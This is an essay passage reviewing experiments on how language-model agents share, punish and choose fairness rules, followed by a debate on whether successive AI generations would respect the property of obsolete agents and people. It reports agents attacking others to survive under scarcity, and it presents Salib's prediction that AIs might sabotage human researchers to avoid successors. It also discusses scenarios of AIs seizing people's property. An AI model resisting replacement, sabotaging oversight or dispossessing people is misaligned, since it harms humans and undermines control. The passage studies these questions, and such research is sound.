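Suppose two designs, X and Y, run in many separate pools. In half of them a copy of X is permanently strong and a copy of Y permanently weak, and in the other half the reverse is true. Strong copies again have an income of 9 and weak copies an income of 1, and each design cares equally about all its own copies. Each strong copy of X loses 0.764 in utility if X shares, and each weak copy of X gains 1.236 if Y shares. X should therefore share if deciding to do so raises its estimate of the probability that Y shares by at least 62 percentage points. If X is strong in three-quarters of the pools, no correlation between the two designs' decisions is high enough to justify sharing, because too few of X's copies need help.

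This reasoning requires X to treat its own choice as evidence about Y's, even though X cannot influence Y. An agent that counts only the effects it causes would keep everything. A strong copy that cared only about itself would also keep everything, because helping a weak copy in another pool would not benefit it.

A party with no power gets no weight of its own in this bargain. Suppose a third design, Z, is weak in every pool. If X shares with Z, no strong copy of Z exists to share with a weak copy of X in return, however similarly X and Z reason. Z could benefit if X or Y happened to care about it, or if they could not tell it apart from designs that are strong elsewhere. A commenter on the essay *acausal normalcy* proposes a more generous test, which counts as a partner anyone who honestly tries to work out the shared norms and follow them. Z might pass that test, but X and Y would have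 no selfish reason to adopt it. People who lost control of their world differ from Z because they could still have counterparts who kept control of theirs and could offer something in return on their behalf, as in Matolcsi's proposal.

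## How do AI agents behave when power is uncertain or unequal?

So far, the argument that AI agents would share has rested mostly on theory and experiments with people. Researchers have also tested AI agents directly. Some asked language models to choose rules behind a veil of ignorance, and others watched groups of agents give, bargain and compete. How much we can learn about insurance from these experiments depends on whether the agents had anything to lose and whether a strong agent could become weak during play.

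### What language models choose behind a veil

Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of AI agents. Each agent ran on a language model instructed to act like a college student. The agents chose among the same four principles, but took turns speaking for up to ten rounds. They earned no money, though their prompts showed a bank balance that rose with their payoffs.

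The main set of 33 groups ran on three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, and 29 of them chose the highest average with a floor. So did 23 of the 34 human groups used for comparison. Deck and colleagues then tried other models and Gemini agents working in different languages.

| Groups | Average with a floor | Maximin | Highest average | Average with a limited gap | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
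| 34 human groups | 23 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 33 Gemini groups | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 33 groups, Chinese models | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 33 groups, other US models | 21 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 34 groups, English | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 34 groups, Mandarin | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 34 groups, Spanish | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

Human groups almost never choose maximin, but groups running on Chinese models (DeepSeek, ChatGLM and Qwen) chose it almost as often as a floor. Changing the language mostly affected whether the agents agreed. Of the 34 Spanish-language groups, 15 reached no agreement, but 17 of the other 19 chose a floor. Greater risk aversion might explain why the Chinese models chose maximin so often, but it does not explain the effect of Spanish well, because an agent that could land in the lowest income class needs the same protection in any language.

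The near-unanimity of the Gemini groups is also less impressive than it looks, because agents shifted their own rankings towards the group's choice more than people did, and those working in English or Mandarin started with fairly similar rankings. When all the agents come from one family of models, their answers are not fully independent.

Dong and colleagues asked four open models to choose among the four societies described earlier, which pay $100,000 or $10,000 (A), $60,000 or $30,000 (B), $50,000 or $35,000 (C), and $40,000 to everyone (D). All the models avoided A. Phi-4 consistently chose D, while Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 favoured B or C.

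The researchers then added social mobility, the chance of moving from the low income to the high one. This should make a selfish chooser more tolerant of inequality, since a low income may not last. DeepSeek-R1 behaved somewhat like such a chooser. It avoided A at first, but chose it in 33 of 100 answers when A came with moderate or high mobility.

Other answers are harder to explain by self-interest. Everyone in society D earns the same, so mobility there cannot change anyone's income. Yet in 400 answers, the models chose D 145 times with high mobility, 45 times with moderate mobility, and never with low mobility. An agent indifferent between these versions of D might pick the one with the most attractive rating, but that would not explain why the models chose D in only 43 of 782 answers in a third survey, which gave it no mobility rating. That survey differed in other ways too, so the missing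 rating may not fully explain the drop.

In the third survey, the models also knew their own position in society. In one version, the model already had an income of $100,000 in society A, and no one in any other society earned more than $60,000. The model chose to stay in only 8 of 100 answers, and in 61 it moved to society C, where the highest income was $50,000. A selfish agent would have stayed, so something other than insurance produced these answers. But the salary was imaginary, so the models lost nothing by giving it up.

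How researchers ask the question can matter as much as the veil. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tested four models from 2024 on problems in which they had to find the fairest way to divide goods among a few people who valued them differently. In one problem, the best match of goods to people left two of them with 45 units of value and the third with 40, and there were 5 units of money to hand out. Giving the money to the third person makes everyone equal, and 55% of people in an earlier experiment had proposed this. GPT-4o proposed it 8% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never did.

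When the researchers offered a menu of ready-made divisions instead, GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70% of the time in all but one. The other two models almost never chose it. Some of the failures in the open-ended version were therefore failures of calculation, which newer models would probably avoid. The contrast also matters for the veil experiments, where the models also picked from a short list. An agent that recognises a floor as the fair option on a list might not propose one when it has to design a rule.

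Hosseini and Khanna also made the model one of the recipients of the goods. Models favoured themselves in some cases and sacrificed their own share in others. People's choices in a similar comparison did not change significantly.

### Choices without a stake

Language models' training data includes a great deal about Rawls, and probably about the experiments that tested his theory. A model that votes for a guaranteed minimum may therefore be repeating what people chose in those experiments. One way to check is to change a famous experiment so that the answer people gave is no longer advantageous.

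Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open models on an altered ultimatum game. All were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal normally leaves both with nothing, though people often refuse low offers. In the altered version, a player who refused received 40 points, so a selfish player should refuse anything below 40.

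Only one model, a version of DeepSeek's R1 and the only one in the set trained to reason, correctly set its limit at the 40 points it was guaranteed if it refused. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is close to the limit people set in the ordinary game. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points. The guarantee is a small floor, and an agent that does not account for the value of a floor has no insurance motive to ask for one, whatever it says about fairness.

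Larger models may do better at such calculations, but they would still have no stake in the answer. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, argues that language models may seem impartial because they have no lasting interests. An ordinary chatbot owns no property and loses nothing when one policy wins over another. An agent with a persistent memory, a role in an organisation and long-term goals might become an interested party. If so, a chatbot's vote for a floor is poor evidence of how such an agent would vote if the floor reduced its own computing time.

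A model might still act as though something were at stake. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes a behavioural test in which an agent has a stake in something if it acts differently when that thing is threatened. The paper points out that in most experiments with models, researchers supply the stake by telling each agent to collect as many points as possible. The results then follow largely from the payoffs and show little about what the models would try to protect without that instruction.

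Anagnou and Salge cite one partial exception, a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami (2025). Its prompt included a warning that agents would die if their energy fell below zero, but no instruction to survive. With GPT-4o and several other models, only 33% of agents carried out a task that required crossing a lethal zone. Under extreme scarcity, the strongest models attacked other agents, at rates of over 80% in some cases. Anagnou and Salge interpret this as a stake in survival that the models picked up from human writing about death, rather than a biological instinct. The agents behaved as if the first premise of the insurance argument were true of them, since they acted to secure their own future. But under scarcity they did so by attacking others, which a protective rule is supposed to prevent.

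### Knowing the odds and ignoring them

Someone buying insurance should be willing to pay more as the risk grows. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this. In its game, six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out all their savings with probability p.

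An equal share of the target is 20 units. If everyone pays it, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, which is worth 40 × (1 − p) on average. Risk-neutral players as a group therefore do better by paying only when p is above 0.5. Cautious players would also pay at lower risks, though no amount of caution justifies paying when p is zero. For example, a player with γ = 1 would accept a certain 20 to avoid even a small chance of ending with nothing.

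Huynh and colleagues first had six copies of the same model play together. Four of the five models they tested paid about 20 units per player whenever there was any risk, while Grok 4.20 usually paid far more. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna still paid when the risk was zero. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, people responded to the size of the risk. Half of the groups met the target at a risk of 90%, and none did at 10%.

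In separate questions that did not affect the game, the researchers asked which gave the higher average payoff: paying an equal share and reaching the target, or paying nothing and missing it. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite usually answered correctly and switched their answers as the risk changed, but their payments in the game hardly changed. Confusion about the odds therefore does not fully explain their payments.

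The researchers saw a larger effect when they removed the moral language from the prompt and told each player that only its own final payoff mattered. The table gives the average total each player paid.

| Model | No risk, ordinary prompt | No risk, selfish prompt | 10% risk, selfish prompt | 90% risk, selfish prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
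| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the selfish prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite behaved much like very cautious buyers of insurance. They paid almost nothing when there was no risk and a full share when the risk was 10%. GPT-5.6 Luna behaved like a less cautious buyer. Models can therefore act on something like an insurance motive when a researcher gives them one. Without the selfish instruction, most seem to pay a fair share out of habit. That habit might protect weak agents more reliably than insurance would, because it does not depend on the risk. It might also be easier to remove, since one sentence in the prompt made two models pay almost nothing when there was no risk.

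Mixed groups were more likely to miss the target. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached it, but when the researchers replaced one of them with Qwen3-235B, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually paid nothing in the last round, even when the group needed its payment, and the Gemini agents had each paid exactly their share, which left no surplus to cover the gap. Several models also took advantage of generous partners. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna paid only 10.5 units when it played with five copies of Grok.

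Competition could make this worse. Within a group, the player who contributes least ends up with the most, unless the catastrophe is certain to take everything. Huynh and colleagues modelled a population of agents that tend to copy whichever model earns more. When the population was a single group of six, copying favoured Qwen, and at a risk of 90%, groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if a model was picked at random. When a population of 30 mixed across many groups, copying favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. A rule that benefits everyone may therefore die out if agents compete only within their own group.

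All six players in this game began as equals, and none had power over the others that another player could take away. A catastrophe struck all of them together, so the experiment varied the chance of a shared disaster, not the chance that a strong agent falls behind while others move ahead.

### When some agents are stronger

*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) studied unequal agents directly. The agents were simpler programs than language models and learned by trial and error, repeating whatever had earned them rewards. In one game, ten agents gathered apples, which grew back only if the agents left some on nearby trees. An agent could also fire a beam that removed another from the game for 25 steps. In one version, five agents earned 1.5 points per apple and the other five earned 0.5.

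Agents that cared only about their own points stripped the trees and fought. A common remedy called inequity aversion deducted points from an agent when others were doing better than it was, and also when it was doing better than others. The low earners always fell behind, so they kept losing points and eventually stopped moving. The high earners collected the remaining apples. Another method encouraged each agent to keep its rewards equal to the group's average. The low earners then aimed their beams at the high earners, because removing a high earner narrowed the gap.

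In both cases, the agents had a built-in dislike of inequality, but this did not lead the strong to share with the weak. Demir and colleagues fixed the problem by comparing each agent with its own past results instead of with the others' raw scores. They illustrate the idea with two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both cooperate, one serves one year and the other six, a gap that looks unfair even though neither has behaved badly. The researchers rescale each prisoner's result so that the worst possible outcome is 0 and the best is 1, and both then score 0.67.

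With this change, and with agents relying only on what they could see or hear from neighbours, both types cooperated more and the low earners stopped singling out the high earners. But under the new rule, an agent that earns 1.5 points per apple still makes three times as much as one that earns 0.5 for the same harvest. The rule is closer to an impartial norm than an egalitarian one, and it resembles Binmore's prediction that people's ideas of fairness will adjust to differences in strength.

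In another version, five agents had a beam with a wider reach. They could shut others out more easily, which gave them more power in the narrow sense used here. Ordinary inequity aversion increased the differences between the two types of agent. The corrected method reduced them, partly because the researchers could weight the fairness term more heavily in some agents than in others. They argue that agents with more influence should meet a higher standard, but the designers imposed that standard on the agents.

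Agents never changed type in any of these games. The switching probability s was zero, so an agent acting only for insurance would have shared nothing. Any cooperation came from rewards the researchers had built in.

*Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) studies reputation in a model where power can change hands. In each meeting, one agent is the donor and can give up a little of its own payoff to give the other a larger benefit. The recipient can do nothing if the donor refuses, but the donor may later be a recipient itself, and other agents will know its reputation. This is close to mutual insurance, since an agent helps one stranger and later receives help from another.

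A norm in this model is a rule for deciding who gets a good reputation. Under Stern Judging, an agent earns a good reputation by helping agents who have one and refusing to help those who don't, and loses it by doing the opposite. Under the more lenient Simple Standing, an agent loses its good reputation only by refusing to help an agent who has one. Smit and Santos divided the population into a majority and a minority and allowed different rules for interactions within a group and between groups, which gave them 256 norms to compare.

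Some norms led to cooperation that was fair to both groups, and others to cooperation that favoured one of them. When the agents had to learn their strategies by trial and error, fewer norms led to fair cooperation. If the benefit of a gift was small compared with what the giver gave up, some agents also had to be cooperative from the start. The majority had more influence than the minority. It could continue to cooperate if the minority refused to help, but the minority could not keep up cooperation even among its own members if the majority refused.

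Agents moved in and out of the donor's position, but not between the majority and the minority. An agent in the majority could therefore expect to need help someday, but never as a member of the minority. The researchers also chose the norms, so their results show which norms would last if a population had them, but not which ones the agents would have picked.

### Giving and punishing among language models

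In a few experiments, large groups of language models have had to weigh their own interests against everyone else's. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) placed 225 agents in nine neighbourhoods with room for 50 each. An agent was best off when its neighbourhood was exactly half full, so the best outcome for everyone was 25 agents in each. But a neighbourhood slightly more than half full was better for an agent than one slightly less than half full.

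Suppose one neighbourhood has 20 residents and another has 29. Under the researchers' formula, an agent that moves from the first to the second raises its own satisfaction from 0.80 to 0.90. The 19 residents it leaves behind each lose 0.04 and the 29 it joins each lose 0.02, so the others lose 1.34 in total while the agent gains 0.10.

Some models, including OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, tended to make such moves but became much more altruistic when the agents could post and "like" anonymous messages on a shared board. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the DeepSeek models put the group first, even when this left them worse off. Li and colleagues call this an inherent difference between models, though the prompt told every agent to consider both its own satisfaction and the group's.

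The agents in this simulation all had the same preferences and the same options. None could force another to leave, so there was no power to gain or lose. Still, the message board suggests that a norm can form without threats among agents that would otherwise act selfishly.

Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2025) in which agents risked elimination. Twelve copies of one model spent twelve rounds deciding how much to give to one another. The better-performing half survived, and new agents read the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies. Over ten generations, giving increased among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among copies of GPT-4o. Populations of Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed. An agent's position could change during the game, but its prompt told it to finish with as many units as possible. Nothing suggests that the agents gave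 because they feared becoming poor. Those that gave may have expected generosity to raise their scores, or may have just followed the survivors' advice.

The clearest case of one-sided power is the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the result. The game lasts a single round, so the dictator never needs anything in return. People give away 28% on average. Bin Tareaf found that none of the twelve open models gave a share within five percentage points of that average.

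A norm that requires the strong to give something up usually has to be enforced with penalties, and Bin Tareaf's models used penalties badly. In one game, four agents contributed to a common fund, and each could also spend points to reduce another's score. This option raises contributions in human experiments, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models with enough data to compare. Contributions tended to fall furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment. In the giving experiment, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher with the option than without it, while the Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources.

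Penalties can also protect the wrong behaviour. Anagnou and Salge describe a simulation by Horiguchi and colleagues (2024) in which agents could punish both cheats and those who failed to punish cheats. In two of the ten runs where the prompt described the agents as very bold and vengeful, nearly all of them cheated and punished anyone who objected. The other agents apparently came to see punishing a cheat as a disturbance of order.

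Results like these can depend on trivial details. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two possible actions in the prompt for a repeated two-player game, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points, although the rules and payoffs stayed the same. A single experiment with one model and one prompt is therefore weak evidence for any claim about how AI agents treat the weak.

### Can agents settle on a shared rule?

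Agents that all want insurance still have to agree on its terms. The naming game is the usual test of whether models can agree. Agents meet in random pairs, each picks a name from a list of ten, and both score points if the names match. In an experiment by Ashery and colleagues (2025), which Anagnou and Salge discuss, populations of 24 agents reliably settled on one name without anyone in charge.

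Anagnou and Salge use the naming game to explain what they count as a norm. Agents must behave alike because of how others would react, and a similar population must be able to settle on a different behavior. The naming game barely meets this definition, because populations settled on different names but chose some much more often than others. In later work by Flint and colleagues (2026), every population above a certain size that reached agreement settled on the same word. In those larger populations, the result depended on a preference that the models shared and that their interactions had strengthened.

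Similarly, most of Bin Tareaf's models agreed on a name quickly, apparently because they favoured the same names. When each agent received the list in its own random order, seven of eight models still agreed every time, but took roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. Copies of one model may therefore settle easily on a protective rule, because they start with similar ideas of what is fair. Agents built on different models would have less in common. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, for example, nearly all the Gemini groups chose a floor, while the groups running on Chinese models split almost evenly between a floor and maximin.

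Choosing a name is also much easier than choosing how much the strong should give up, because all the names bring the same reward and no agent has a reason to hold out for a particular one. In a shared pool of computing time, the fastest agent would prefer a floor of five hours to one of 20, and no floor to either.

Human experience suggests that the need for insurance may not determine the terms people agree on. Anagnou and Salge mention a survey of more than 300 Indian villages in which tenants paid their landlords a share of the crop. Such contracts are common partly because they spread the risk of a bad harvest. Almost everyone within a village used the same shares, but the shares differed between villages even when soil, rainfall and farm size were similar. Two populations of AI agents facing the same risks might likewise settle on very different floors.

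### Varying the chance of losing power

None of these experiments varied a strong agent's chance of becoming weak and then measured the norm the agents adopted. Dong and colleagues came closest by varying social mobility, but they asked about the chance of rising from a low income, and their models answered a survey without having to share anything.

A suitable test would use the two-agent model described earlier and vary s, the probability that the strong and weak agents change places. Insurance alone would sustain gifts only when s was above one threshold, and equal sharing only above a higher one. An altruistic agent would give at every value of s, including zero. So would an agent that shares out of habit, as most of the models in Huynh and colleagues' game seemed to do.

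Researchers would first have to measure each model's risk aversion, because it changes both thresholds. They would also need to stop the models from recognising the experiment. Neuman suggests inventing groups with unfamiliar names, so that a model cannot rely on what it has read about the rich and the poor. Neuman also suggests comparing models that know their position with models that do not. Anagnou and Salge's definition suggests also removing the agents' ability to reward or punish one another. If the strong agents still gave as much, neither hope of future help nor fear of punishment would explain why.

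## Would AI systems protect obsolete agents because they expect to become obsolete?

An AI model that has fallen behind can seldom do much in return for the newer models whose protection it needs. Guive Assadi's essay *The case for AI property rights* suggests that a newcomer might help anyway, because even newer systems will later overtake it, and it will not want them to follow a rule that lets the strong take whatever the obsolete own.

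Assadi is mainly interested in protecting people. In the future Assadi describes, AIs do all the useful work and people live on income from land, shares and other property, which makes people the first obsolete agents. AIs could take that property by force. Assadi proposes letting AIs earn wages, make contracts and own property, so that they too would suffer if ownership became insecure.

Barnett (2024) had already made a similar argument in *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"*. Barnett wrote that AIs would also "get old", and so would not want a norm of seizing wealth from the kind of agent they would one day become. Salib and Goldstein (2026) recommend the same rights for a different reason. They expect AIs to keep wanting human labour, for instance to maintain data centres, and repeated trade to keep the peace. Assadi's argument is meant to hold even when nobody wants to hire people, so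 it relies much more on insurance.

### Alaska and the fear of being next

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because every other owner would then wonder whether they were next, and people stop building things they expect to lose. Assadi's essay also cites Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized industry and crops without compensation. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, though a civil war was also under way.

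The comparison with the states only partly fits obsolete owners. Filan, the host, points out that secure property is useful because it encourages people to produce things, whereas the people in Assadi's future produce nothing. Any state could also lose to a coalition of the other 49 today, so each already has a reason to fear the precedent. By contrast, the most capable AIs have little to fear until more capable ones appear, so their restraint depends on what they expect from their successors.

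### A chain of successors

Suppose that AIs arrive in generations, and that each generation could seize everything the earlier ones own. Doing so would gain it G. With probability q, a successor later overtakes it, follows its example and takes its property, a loss of L. If it refrains, the successor refrains too. With δ as the discount factor for the wait, the generation refrains if

G ≤ δqL.

If G = 1, L = 10 and δ = 0.9, q must be at least 0.11. This fairly small chance of falling behind is enough because the generation has ten times as much to lose as to gain.

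The successor spares obsolete agents out of self-interest rather than gratitude, because its own successors will later decide whether to spare it. For this to work, each generation has to know how the previous one behaved and spare only the agents that spared others. If it treated them all alike, agents would gain nothing by sparing their predecessors.

How much L exceeds G depends largely on how fast wealth grows. If each generation accumulates ten times as much as the one before, the earlier generations together own about a ninth of what the newest has, and q must be at least 0.12. If each accumulates three times as much, the earlier ones own about half as much as the newest, and q must be at least 0.56. If each accumulates twice as much, the earlier ones own about as much as the newest, and the chain fails even when a successor is certain.

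Damage to the wider economy, as in Russia, would make restraint easier to sustain. So would risk aversion, but a risk-averse generation might want a norm closer to a guaranteed minimum than to full property rights. Such a norm would forbid total seizure but allow a tax.

The model treats a generation as a single decision-maker, but a generation may contain millions of separate agents. Marcel D, a commenter on Barnett's post, objects that one agent's theft would hardly affect whether the norm survived, so each agent might as well steal before the others do. Barnett replies that laws deal with individual theft, while the norm governs what a group decides together. If we learned that a country was about to take the savings of everyone over 90, we would assume it had decided this collectively.

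Barnett's reply works if the agents decide whether to seize property by something like a vote, because each then chooses for its whole generation. It works less well if seizure starts with separate attempts by individual agents. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5% chance of trying to seize property, and that every attempt gives the others less reason to hold back. Among 200 such AIs, the chance that at least one tries is 63%. Assadi answers that AIs might police one another, but they would then need to punish seizures from obsolete owners as well as refrain from seizing property themselves.

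### When the chain has an end

A generation that knows it is the last has a q of zero, so it seizes property whenever there is anything to gain. If everyone knows that there will be exactly ten generations, the tenth will take what it can, however the ninth behaved. The ninth therefore gains nothing by refraining, and it seizes property too. The eighth can foresee this and does the same, and so on back to the first, so the norm never takes hold.

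The norm can survive if nobody knows when the chain will end. But only a successor that expects successors of its own has a reason to keep the norm, so q has to be the chance that such a successor arrives. If a generation has a 14% chance of falling behind, but 30% of its possible successors would know they were the last, q is 9.8%, which is too low to sustain the norm.

Filan suggests that progress might stop once AIs get all they can from each atom of matter. Assadi replies that economies also change for social reasons, such as better ways of running large companies, and that even random changes in fashion could make an AI's skills obsolete. But an AI that loses its job to a change in fashion may still be able to defend its property, and so have little need for a protective norm.

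Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter on Barnett's post, expects the chain to end early because someone will solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Each generation could then build successors that shared its goals and would have no reason to fear them. An AI might also achieve rough alignment by making itself smarter in steps and checking how it felt about the result. The last generation to worry about losing its property would probably be people, or the first AIs to gain substantial power.

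Barnett replies that alignment will always be a matter of degree, since even a person's values change slightly from day to day. Greenblatt thinks the loss from imperfect alignment will shrink quickly over the generations. The chain model supports Greenblatt on one point, that alignment need not be perfect to remove the motive. With the original numbers, a successor that preserved 90% of what its predecessor valued would reduce L from 10 to 1, and no q would then be high enough. If L started at 100, the successor would have to preserve nearly 99%.

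In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) gives reasons to think that alignment will be hard for AIs too. He asks whether an AI should act to avoid a more capable successor. Suppose an AI has learned to make paper clips, and its goal counts only the clips it makes itself. If it gives a more capable AI a copy of that goal, the new AI will count only its own clips, and the two will compete for the same steel.

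Rewarding both AIs for the same output would not solve the problem, because they could learn different lessons from it. One might learn to value bending metal into clips, while the other might learn to value casting them. Salib cites a system that learned to collect keys and open chests in an environment where keys were scarce. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. An AI also cannot simply copy its learned goals into a successor, because current methods cannot locate those goals in its network.

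However, an AI that fears its successors may try to prevent them instead of insuring itself against them. Salib predicts that AIs would put off improving themselves until they had solved alignment, and might sabotage human researchers trying to build better models. Blocking successors would lower q and solving alignment would lower L, and either would remove the AIs' reason to protect obsolete agents. Salib grants that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a system perfectly aligned to it. This reason is therefore strongest while new generations keep arriving and existing AIs can neither stop nor align them, and that period could be short.

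### Useful and useless agents

AIs might protect only the agents that still do useful work. Filan raises this possibility after Assadi describes an economy with people at the bottom and three kinds of AI above them, A, B and C, in increasing order of ability. The B and C AIs would have a reason to leave the A AIs alone as long as the A AIs did part of the work. Assadi replies that the A AIs will eventually be useless too, but will still own their savings. A rule that lets others take everything from the useless is bad for anyone who plans to retire. This is a good reply, because any generation that can become obsolete may one day lose its savings under such a rule.

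An AI that could always upgrade itself might never become obsolete. Assadi asks why people could not be upgraded too, perhaps as digital copies of their brains. Filan thinks this would be harder, since evolution did not design brains for updates, whereas developers can record an AI's training and build it to be easy to modify. Even if people could be upgraded, they would be safe because they were useful, and AIs would still have no insurance motive to protect anyone who could not upgrade. Agents that serve users are already close to being always upgradable, because a user can move an agent to a newer model.

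Assadi gives another reason why AIs that never expect to fall behind might protect obsolete agents. Suppose these AIs make up 60% of the workforce, weaker AIs make up the other 40%, and people do no work. If the strongest AIs seized people's property, the weaker ones might fear being next and refuse to work for the same wages. For example, if the weaker AIs earned 40 units a year and demanded 5% more to cover the risk, the strongest would pay an extra 2 units every year in return for a one-time gain of 1 unit from the seizure.

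This threat works even when q is zero, so it could restrain a last generation. The weaker AIs would be insuring themselves, but the strongest would be giving in to pressure, and only if they could not easily replace the weaker ones. Filan points out that the strongest AIs could seize the weaker AIs' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs could destroy the computers first, and that the economy may always need small, cheap models for repetitive tasks. Filan expects owners to guard computers more closely as they become more valuable. Neither has much evidence about which side would win.

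### A rule that leaves people out

AIs could also protect all AIs, including obsolete ones, and still take everything from people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this objection in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two AIs could agree to respect each other's property without agreeing that people own anything. Other AIs would no more see an AI that took a person's land as a thief than we see a farmer as a thief for taking a hen's eggs. An AI that protects obsolete AIs because it expects to become one doesn't have the same reason to protect people, since it cannot expect to become human.

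Assadi asks why AIs would unite against people when they could form alliances that include people. Most natural dividing lines do not lead to war, and the culture of current models does not seem especially alien. Denying AIs any rights might itself set them against people, as slavery set slaves against the free. These are reasons to think AIs might not single people out, but they do not show that AIs would lose anything by doing so.

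For insurance to give AIs a reason to protect people, the exclusion has to be likely to spread. Let c be the chance that, if AIs take people's property, an AI that later falls behind will lose its property as a result. The condition becomes

G ≤ δqcL.

With the earlier numbers and c = 0.2, q must be at least 0.56. If c is below 0.11, no q is high enough.

Assadi illustrates how an exclusion can spread with the experience of Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler. Niemöller became a dissident only when the regime began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. But one example is weak evidence of how often exclusions spread, and people have excluded animals from property rights for thousands of years.

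AIs might be able to keep c low on purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to inspect one another's minds, which would let them check that an AI willing to rob people would not rob other AIs. They might also redesign themselves to be easier to trust, or jointly build an AI to enforce their agreements. People could not take part because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a deceptive one.

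Assadi doubts that AIs will coordinate this well. Even rational parties can fail to reach a deal if each has private information about its own strength, or if they cannot bind their future selves. AIs also cannot inspect a successor that does not exist yet. They may be sure that today's AIs distinguish between robbing people and robbing AIs, but a future generation might instead distinguish between robbing its own members and robbing anything older. This is probably the best reason to think c is above zero.

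More capable parties do not always seize the property of weaker ones. Amazon uses legal and software systems that someone selling ice cream on a beach may never understand, yet it leaves the seller's property alone. Assadi concludes that weaker parties can keep trading in the ways they understand. However, the seller has the protection of courts and police that Amazon does not control, and people might have no such protection from AIs.

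Filan also suspects that AIs will develop ways of cooperating that are as far beyond people as language is beyond animals. They might run detailed simulations of a partner before agreeing to a deal. Assadi replies that AIs capable of one such advance may still fear the next. That reply brings back the problem of the last generation, since the AIs that make the final advance have no later one to fear.

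AIs might still respect people's property because that is the easiest thing to do. In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares people to pensioners. Patel estimates that Americans with six-figure salaries give up about 20% of their income to support the old, mostly because emigrating or becoming an outlaw would be worse. But pensioners can vote, and many taxpayers love their parents and expect to retire themselves. A reader of Patel's essay objects that groups that lose all their economic power rarely keep their political power, citing the European aristocracy. Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) describes property rights as entries in government databases that people already routinely ignore.

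### Tasmania and other conquests

Assadi argues that conquerors have rarely taken everything, even from much weaker societies. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility. The most plausible case Assadi knows of where taking everything clearly served the conquerors' interests is the 19th-century British colonisation of Tasmania.

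In Assadi's account, rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many technologies. When the British arrived, they found no central authority to negotiate with. Colonists and Tasmanians fought, colonists killed many Tasmanians, and the authorities moved the survivors to a penal colony. Assadi says this group died out, but that some people today descend from Tasmanian women and seal hunters.

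Assadi gives two reasons to expect a different outcome with AI. The gap between people and AIs will start smaller, and both will have lived under the same property laws before the gap becomes very large. The insurance argument adds a third reason, which is that AIs will know from the start that successors are likely. The colonists had little reason to expect a stronger people to arrive and treat them as they had treated the Tasmanians, so their q was close to zero.

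Tasmania is therefore a poor test of the chain model, and so are the cases in which conquerors showed restraint. Assadi's own explanation for keeping the Aztec nobles is that it made the country easier to run. The treatment of the Cherokees does not fit the insurance argument either. President Andrew Jackson's government broke treaties with them and took their land. Assadi considers this a mistake even on selfish grounds, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust the United States. That loss of reputation would have mattered even to a country certain of staying strong.

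Thomas Jefferson had earlier planned to press the Cherokees and other tribes to give up most of their land in return for farming tools and training. When Filan asks about this plan, Assadi calls it economically rational, though not necessarily just. So even in Assadi's view, a selfish strong party may find it worthwhile to take a great deal, as long as it doesn't take everything.

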